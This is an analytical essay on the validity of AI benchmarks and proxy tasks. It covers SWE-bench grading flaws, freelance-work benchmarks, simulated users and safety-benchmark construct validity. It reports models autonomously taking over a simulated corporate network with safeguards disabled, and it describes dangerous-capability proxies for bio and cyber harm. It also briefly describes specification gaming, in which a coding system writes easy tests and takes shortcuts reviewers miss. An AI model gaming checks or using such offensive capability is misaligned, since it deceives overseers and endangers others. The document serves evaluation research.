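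The trend is the weakest part of the study. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it went the other way. The study supports the claim that automated scores greatly overstated how much mergeable code these models produced in a single attempt. It doesn't show whether the gap is growing, and 24 points isn't a sound standard deduction for newer models.

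An evaluator can estimate her own grader's error with a much smaller study. In the invented benchmark of 500 faults, the system passed on 300. Suppose an expert reviews a random 50 of the passes and accepts 30, then reviews a random 50 of the 200 failures and accepts 2. The estimated number of acceptable repairs is 300 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.04, or 188, which lowers the score from 60% to about 38%. The expert reviews some failures because tests can also reject good repairs. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it checked the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, it found a valid change for only one issue.

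### Faulty tests and contamination

OpenAI found many more cases in which tests rejected correct solutions. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. In one case, the original change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.

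OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A system that failed all 82 could score at most 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. The 16% is also compatible with METR's 1 in 27, because a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 19%.

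Contamination inflates scores. It occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or their answers. SWE-bench draws on public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which later release of the software had introduced that parameter.

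For a wider check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. Epoch deletes the project's later history, but that can't remove information already in the model.

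The two faults also interact. A test that requires an unmentioned function name lowers the score of a model that works only from the description, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. A higher score may then reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than more skill. OpenAI didn't estimate how much memorization raised each model's score, so its audit can't be used to correct old scores. The audit shows that small differences between high scores on SWE-bench Verified are poor evidence about which model is the better programmer. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination.

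OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 of them as broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

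OpenAI blames the source material, since programmers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and the tests check one particular change rather than every acceptable one. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks for testing models. That would probably make grading fairer, but the tasks would no longer be a sample of what programmers do, so anyone making claims about everyday work would have to show that the tasks resemble it. Keeping real tasks and paying people to grade them is the more direct solution, but it costs more.

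### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects and has people judge the results, which is expensive. The agent receives a project's brief and input files and produces its own version of the work. Three evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They keep 230 of the 240 projects private to guard against contamination.

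In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. Even if the projects were a purely random sample, chance would account for only about six points either way, so the rise since 2025 is real progress on this kind of project.

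The grading has become harder, though. In 2025 the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything they saw was a clear failure. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time. The 2025 agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the new score is reliable, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. A useful control would be to commission a second freelancer for some projects and have the evaluators grade that work blind, as METR did with human code.

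The automation rate also gives a small logo and a large architectural model equal weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The 41.3% supports the claim that an agent can complete about two-fifths of self-contained freelance projects like these to a standard that trained evaluators think a client would accept. It doesn't mean that AI can do two-fifths of remote work, let alone two-fifths of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people on the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

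### A simulated company network

A break-in is easier to grade than a design, because the attacker either gains control or doesn't. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated network, which represents an invented company that does sensitive research. According to the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to find out whether a model could discover and use its own way through a network that security experts had reviewed and that had no planted weaknesses. The task and the grader both measured this directly, since the model had to attack such a network and a run counted as a success if the model gained administrative control of the research systems.

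Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

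Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on it were below 78%, the model would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But more attempts on the same network can't show how much success varies between companies. To claim that the model can compromise most company networks, an evaluator would need to test it on a sample of them.

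This network also differs from most real ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, which is appropriate for testing what a model can do but not for making claims about the version the public uses.

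A setup mistake also gave the models a head start. The institute meant them to begin outside the protected part of the network, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services without first compromising any outer machines. They had no login details, but were otherwise in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result therefore supports the claim that the two Astra models, with safeguards off, can take over this network from that position when nobody is defending it. It doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside or avoided detection by a security team. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

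The caveats matter less when the result is used to refute a reassuring claim. Anyone who had claimed that no current model could compromise a hardened network without human help would have to drop or considerably narrow that claim, because a single fair counterexample refutes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

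## Choosing a proxy task

The AI Security Institute could test directly whether a model can take over a company's network because it used a fictional company. An evaluator who is worried about pathogens can't let a volunteer make one with a model's help, so they have to test a different task and argue that the result carries over.

An evaluator has good reason to use a proxy when the target is a construct, or when a direct test would be dangerous, too slow or too expensive. Tests of agents, for example, often need browsers, code repositories or sealed-off computers. *PACE* (2026) explores whether a carefully chosen set of cheaper questions could serve as a proxy for these tests, since both draw on skills such as planning and writing code. The evaluator can still run a slow or expensive test occasionally to check the proxy, but she can't do this with a dangerous one.

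### How Google DeepMind uses proxies

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind looks for dangerous capabilities. Researchers work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, then set a capability threshold, the level at which the model would significantly increase a person's ability to do so compared with existing tools. They test the model on proxy tasks to see how close it is to the threshold. The tests take four forms:

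- multiple-choice questions, on the assumption that the score goes together with the knowledge the model can pass on
- agent tasks, in which a model with a scaffold attempts activities that an attacker might need to carry out
- open-ended questions, with a person scoring the answers
- uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult or dangerous task

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases his ability to cause harm is too vague to test until someone defines "meaningfully" and decides which weapons count. Many complete tests would be unethical or too expensive, so the company might instead test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesizing a pathogen. It also can't test constantly, so it sets the alarm below the threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards.

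The company mostly uses these tasks to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, so the serious error is to give a low score to a model that could do much better. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. A low score is weak evidence of low capability unless the testers have tried about as hard to raise it as a motivated attacker would.

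### Questions, components and harmless substitutes

Knowledge questions are usually the easiest proxy to run. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and states the assumption that the questions cover the type of information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm. If so, a low score suggests that the model can't give such help, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can. A low score can mislead if the questions cover the wrong knowledge, or if the model can look up in use what it couldn't recall in the test. Google therefore also had experts question the model at length. The model's open-ended answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web, and they lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need.

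A second kind of proxy is one component of a longer task. Google, for example, studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases and asked experts what each phase had cost. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro separate challenges that tested the key skills. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of this test, but in the second version it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish.

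Testing one component as a proxy for the whole attack assumes that the component accounts for much of the difficulty and that the attacker can manage the rest. If a phase makes up 20% of an attack's cost, a model that does it for free saves the attacker at most 20%. If a model must complete all seven phases alone and succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time without retries. The proxy fails when the main obstacle is in another phase or in connecting the phases.

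An evaluator can also use a harmless task with the same structure as the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking people to design a protocol for making a benign protein from mail-order materials, as a proxy for planning how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. This works if the two tasks are difficult for the same reasons. But someone ordering materials for a benign protein doesn't have to hide their purpose from suppliers, and concealment may be the hardest part of the dangerous task.

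### Simulated environments and simulated users

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, puts the agent in a simulated environment. The agent works for an invented airline or shop, with a customer database and company policies to follow, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The evaluator assumes that the simulation contains the obstacles that matter in real work and that the program's standard of success is the right one. The institute's simulated network lacked one such obstacle, since nobody was defending it.

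Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared the verdicts of τ-bench's scoring program with those of people who had just used the agent. The people judged the agent successful on 70.6% of the tasks the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partially successful on 33% of those it had passed. People can misjudge success, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules, but the program's score is clearly a poor proxy for customer satisfaction.

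In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It is a proxy for real customers, and the benchmark assumes that it provides information, misunderstands and loses patience in much the same way they do. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulator with 451 people, keeping the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators were too easy to serve, since they tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained about mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as people were. The comparison probably understates the gap, because the people were paid to play customers and had no money of their own at stake.

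The error from simulated users varies with the task, the group being simulated and the simulator, so an evaluator can't subtract it as a constant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. They were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other groups. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same agent with seven simulators on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, so a developer could gain 15 points by switching simulators.

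Better instructions may not make simulators much more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to make it more lifelike. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. Evaluators who use simulated patients to test medical advice need a similar check.

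### Two basic faults

Most of these failures are examples of the two faults Messick named. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the proxy leaves out part of the target. A model can correctly describe every step of growing cells, but a beginner who follows its advice may still ruin the culture because he has never held a pipette. Google acknowledges that its evaluations are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm" when a task depends on this kind of unwritten skill. Adding more written questions, however good, won't fix that, but it does help when the test is too small. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticizes studies that use a single moral dilemma to represent all of ethical reasoning. A wider range of dilemmas would improve those studies.

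The other fault, construct-irrelevant variance, means that the score depends on something besides the target. Answer format is a common cause. MMMU Pro is a benchmark of questions about images. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing should give about 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model reached 51% when it saw only the answer options. Suppose the same model scores 70% on the full test. Then at least 19 of those points come from questions it got right only when it could also see the question and image. For the rest, the score doesn't distinguish between using the image and using a pattern in the options.

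*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that success without seeing the question isn't always shallow, because a model may infer the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* separates the two strategies by having models guess the missing question and checking the guess against the real one. The distinction matters for a claim about reasoning but not for one about understanding images, because neither strategy shows that the model understood an image.

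Instructions can cause the same fault. A researcher who wants to measure a model's attitude to risk may find that it just calculates which bet pays more on average. But if she then tells the model how cautious to be, she is measuring how well it follows instructions rather than its attitude to risk.

### When developers optimise for the proxy

A proxy task can be good when an evaluator adopts it and get worse as developers work to raise their scores on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

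In a hypothetical test of 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, each with four options, a model can solve 40 of the problems. It guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, so it scores 55. Its developers then train two new versions. They train version A on similar questions, and it learns that very short options are usually wrong, which lets it rule out two options per question. It can still solve only 40 problems, but it guesses 30 of the other 60 correctly and scores 70. They train version B on laboratory work, and it can solve 50 problems. It guesses a quarter of the other 50 correctly and scores about 62.

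| Version | Problems understood | Correct guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Version A's score has risen by 15 points with no gain in understanding. Developers who choose by score will release A and discard B, even if nobody cheats. A second test in a different format, which the developers never train on or use to pick versions, would reveal the problem. On a test where the models had to write their own answers and couldn't guess, A would score 40 and B 50.

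The same thing can happen during training, when a system is rewarded for something its designers didn't quite want. This is known as specification gaming. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that is rewarded when reviewers accept its changes. It learns to write tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts reviewers are unlikely to notice.

Simulated users could have a similar effect. Jain and Sandhu found that when simulated customers volunteered information too early, the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful task, but its success rate barely changed. An agent trained with such customers might earn full reward without learning to ask for what it needs, though Jain and Sandhu didn't train any agents to test this.

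### Measuring how similar two tasks are

When a target task is too dangerous to test, the argument for a proxy often depends mainly on an expert's opinion that the two tasks are alike. Vaccaro and colleagues want to replace that opinion with numbers. They measure harmful capability uplift as the performance of people with the AI system divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 2 means people do twice as well with the system.

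Their example framework describes each task by 18 numbers, which cover the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge, the resources and the risks. A formula combines the two lists, weighted by importance, into a similarity index. For the benign protein and the acquisition plan it gives 0.78. A second formula turns the similarity *S* into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59*S*))

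With *S* = 0.78, the probability is 0.88. This probability shouldn't reassure anyone, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

The index also needs work. With equal weights, the cosine, a standard measure of similarity between lists of numbers, is 0.90 for this pair. It is 0.91 for the benign protein task and an imaginary task that scores 0.5 on everything, so a value of 0.90 doesn't show that two tasks are closely matched. A single number also hides where the tasks differ. The cosine is 0.99 on the 14 numbers for thinking, knowledge and resources but only 0.65 on the four for risk, largely because the benign task scores 0.9 for detectability and the harmful one 0.3. An evaluator would learn more from the individual differences than from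 the overall score. Vaccaro and colleagues present the framework as a starting point and leave the choice of features and weights to experts and experiments.

### Is an R² of 0.25 enough?

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose that a proxy should prove itself on safe tasks that resemble it before anyone extends its results to the dangerous target. As an example of a pass mark they suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² compares the errors of a set of predictions with the errors from guessing the average every time:

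R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is an actual result, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. If guessing the average gives squared errors totaling 100, and the proxy's predictions reduce the total to 75, R² is 0.25. "Out-of-sample" means the cases are new. This matters because a flexible formula can fit old data almost perfectly and still predict badly.

An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and makes the typical error only about 13% smaller, since √0.75 is 0.87. For a safety example, suppose that uplift ratios average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and that anything above 3 is unacceptable. A new model then gets a reassuring proxy result, one standard deviation below average. If both quantities are normally distributed, the chance that its true uplift is above 3 is as follows.

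| Correlation between proxy and target | R² | Chance of unacceptable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Less than 0.001% |

A proxy that just meets the requirement cuts the danger to about a quarter, so it is useful for deciding which models to test first. It can't support a claim that a model is unable to help with a catastrophe, because a 4% chance of being wrong is far too high. That chance could be higher, since the 0.25 comes from safe tasks and the relation may be weaker for the dangerous one. The framework's appendix requires even less, a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06.

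This is hard to reconcile with another of Vaccaro and colleagues' principles, that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. A pass mark for proxies should follow the same principle. The evaluator could first state how often she is prepared to miss a dangerous model, then work out how strong the relation has to be.

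### Writing the justification

An evaluator should write down her case for a proxy before she sees any scores, while she has no result to defend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a version of this rule for its automated tests, which measure proxies. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level, and it can then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials, to check the results. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for people who design or interpret benchmarks.

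A justification can fit on one page. The example below is for a fictional online shop that tests each weekly update of its customer-service agent on simulated customers.

| What to record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent correctly settles at least 70% of return requests from real customers |
| Reason for using a proxy | A direct test would need hundreds of customers every week |
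| Linking assumption | Updates that do better with simulated customers also do better with real ones |
| Parts of the target left out | Angry customers, missing order numbers, people writing in a second language |
| Other influences on the score | The simulator volunteers details; the grading program rejects some valid solutions |
| Evidence for the link | Staff grade 100 real conversations per version, for two versions each quarter |
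| Optimisation | Developers see the weekly score but never train on the real conversations |
| Permitted use | Choosing which update to try on a few customers, but not advertising a 70% success rate |
| When to stop using it | The real conversations reverse the ranking of the two versions, or the simulator changes |

The evidence in this example is limited, and the shop should say so in the justification. With 100 conversations, the margin of error on a 70% success rate is about nine points either way. The quarterly check would probably detect a simulator that overstates the agent's success rate by 20 points, but it could easily miss one that overstates it by five.

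## Testing whether a proxy measures the intended property

An online shop can check its simulated customers against real ones, but an evaluator measuring a property such as honesty or reasoning has no such direct check. She can only compare her test with other imperfect tests, so she needs to work out which of them should agree with it and which should not.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

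*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats a test score as depending on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. If two multiple-choice tests of honesty rank language models in the same order, the cause may be honesty, or it may be that some models are better at multiple choice. To tell these apart, an evaluator measures at least two properties in at least two formats and correlates every test with every other. The table of correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

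In this invented example, the properties are reasoning and honesty. The formats are multiple choice and written answers that another model grades.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.35 | | |
| Reasoning, written | **0.70** | 0.20 | |
| Honesty, written | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.30 |

The bold figures are correlations between tests of the same property in different formats. Campbell and Fiske had four requirements:

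- The bold figures should be well above zero. This is convergent validity.
- They should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither property nor format, here 0.20 and 0.15.
- They should be higher than the correlations between tests of different properties in the same format, here 0.35 and 0.30.
- The properties should relate to each other in the same way whatever the format. This needs at least three properties. If reasoning is closer to knowledge than to honesty in multiple choice, it should also be closer in written answers.

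The example meets the three requirements that apply to it. Format still has some effect, since reasoning and honesty correlate at about 0.33 when measured in the same format and 0.18 when measured in different formats. If the bold figures had been 0.35 and 0.30, and the same-format figures 0.70 and 0.60, the scores would mostly reflect format.

Published tests often correlated poorly with tests meant to measure the same trait in a different way. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, students' ratings of their peers' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds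 of task. These correlations gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate trait.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the full design to language models that play users with particular personalities. Measurements of the same trait by different methods correlated significantly in 99% of 360 comparisons, but only 68% of the comparisons met all of the first three requirements. An evaluator who checked only for agreement would have greatly overestimated the quality of the measurements.

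### Safety scores that follow general capability

AI benchmarks rarely come in such sets, so researchers have used simpler checks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks just rank models by general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models (the first principal component). It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

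They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
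|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −0.88 |

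For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. A strong negative correlation also doesn't mean that a test is independent of capability. WMDP ranks models in nearly the reverse order of capability because it counts hazardous knowledge as unsafe, and more capable models know more. This ranking is reasonable for a test of hazardous knowledge, and a developer can't improve the score simply by making the model larger.

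The scoring rule alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose model A always gives a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Model B always gives a confidence of 80% and is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 plus 0.1² for its calibration error, or 0.10. B gets the better score despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for Brier scores but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

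### Comparing 56 benchmarks with each other

A comparison with general capability can't show whether two tests of bias measure the same thing. To examine this, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, September 2026). They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, because developers describe what their benchmarks measure in many different words.

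They left out eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored hardly better than the median model. The other four seemed to rank models by how well they followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required one-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48, then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same concept and pairs with different concepts.

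They also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks, using a latent trait model. A latent trait is an unobserved quantity, estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version they used, the chance that model *m* gets item *i* right is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θ is the model's trait and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with *b* = 0 and a 27% chance on one with *b* = 2.

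For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice to 80% of the answers, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They used both versions to predict the other 20% and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate θs predict no better than a shared one, the benchmarks probably measure much the same thing. The gains from separate θs were small throughout, so they are mainly useful for comparing one kind of pair with another.

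### What agreed and what did not

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often gave conflicting results. The average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs of bias, refusal or safety-detection tests had correlations around or below zero. Separate traits improved the AUC by 0.032 for pairs of safety tests of the same concept, compared with 0.012 for capability tests. A developer who says a new model is "less biased" has to name the test, because another test might rank the models differently.

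Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, two tests of different capabilities agreed as well as two tests of the same one. Using separate traits improved the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and by only 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge test. These benchmarks therefore give little support for profiling a model as strong in reasoning but weak in knowledge.

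The results did support a distinction between refusal tests, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal tests, which reward it for answering harmless ones that look similar. Scores on the two had an average correlation of −0.42, and using separate traits for them improved the AUC by 0.062. But a single trait, general caution, could produce a negative correlation by raising one score and lowering the other. The formula with a shared θ can't represent that unless one set of scores is reversed, and Desai and colleagues mention doing this only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The two kinds of test clearly give different information, but they may not measure two independent properties.

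### Does answer format matter more than concept?

Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests would correlate, based on whether the two tests shared a format or a concept. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When they reduced format to two categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. This looks like a failure of Campbell and Fiske's third requirement.

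These coefficients are weaker evidence than they seem, because nine of the ten refusal tests used a language model as the grader and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did. A regression can't reliably separate the effect of model grading from the effect of testing refusal when the two nearly always occur together in this set. The clearest exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one test.

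The bias benchmarks provide better evidence, because several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If they measured racial and gender bias themselves, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for the scores from the same benchmark. The scores evidently depend heavily on how each benchmark was built, although this result doesn't show whether the answer format, the wording or the scoring rule is responsible.

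The main findings don't depend on old models. Desai and colleagues repeated nine analyses separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight results held in both groups, and the ninth was in the same direction but less certain. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests grew from 0.21 in the older group to 0.38 in the newer one. But even the newer group includes few of the strongest models of late 2026.

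### Why BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning

BBQ (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests for social bias with 58,492 questions. Some are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't contain the answer. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A model that associates strength with men may choose John, but so may a model that doesn't notice that the text gives no evidence either way. A model that reasons carefully can answer correctly even if it has the stereotype.

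In the other half of the test, the text supplies the answer. In one example, a boy finds his maths class too easy and a girl is afraid of failing it, and the question is who is bad at maths. Answering mainly requires reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues looked for bias in these questions by comparing accuracy when the right answer fits a stereotype with accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose one model scores 92% when the answer fits the stereotype and 88% when it doesn't, while a weaker model scores 60% in both cases. Only the stronger model shows bias, but it has the higher overall accuracy, at 90% against 60%.

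Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning than to bias. Ignoring the signs of the correlations, they found that its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is solid evidence that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias, but the standard it failed was low, because the bias tests hardly agreed with each other. As a check, they made the same comparison for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and found that it correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability.

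The result also depends on the scoring. Desai and colleagues averaged the two halves of BBQ, but in Ren and colleagues' older data, scores on the questions with an answer in the text correlated 0.77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated −0.37. An evaluator should report the halves separately, along with the bias score that BBQ provides. Developers often report only accuracy. In the releases Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

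### When general ability hides a distinction

Knowledge and reasoning may be distinct even if their tests don't separate them, because the general advantage of larger models can hide smaller differences. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate 0.85 with each other, a reasoning and a knowledge test correlate 0.80, and every test correlates 0.85 with general ability. The figures 0.85 and 0.80 look almost the same. But the correlation that remains among models of equal general ability is

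(*r* − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²)

which is 0.46 for the two reasoning tests and 0.28 for the mixed pair. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make this kind of correction and suggest it for future work.

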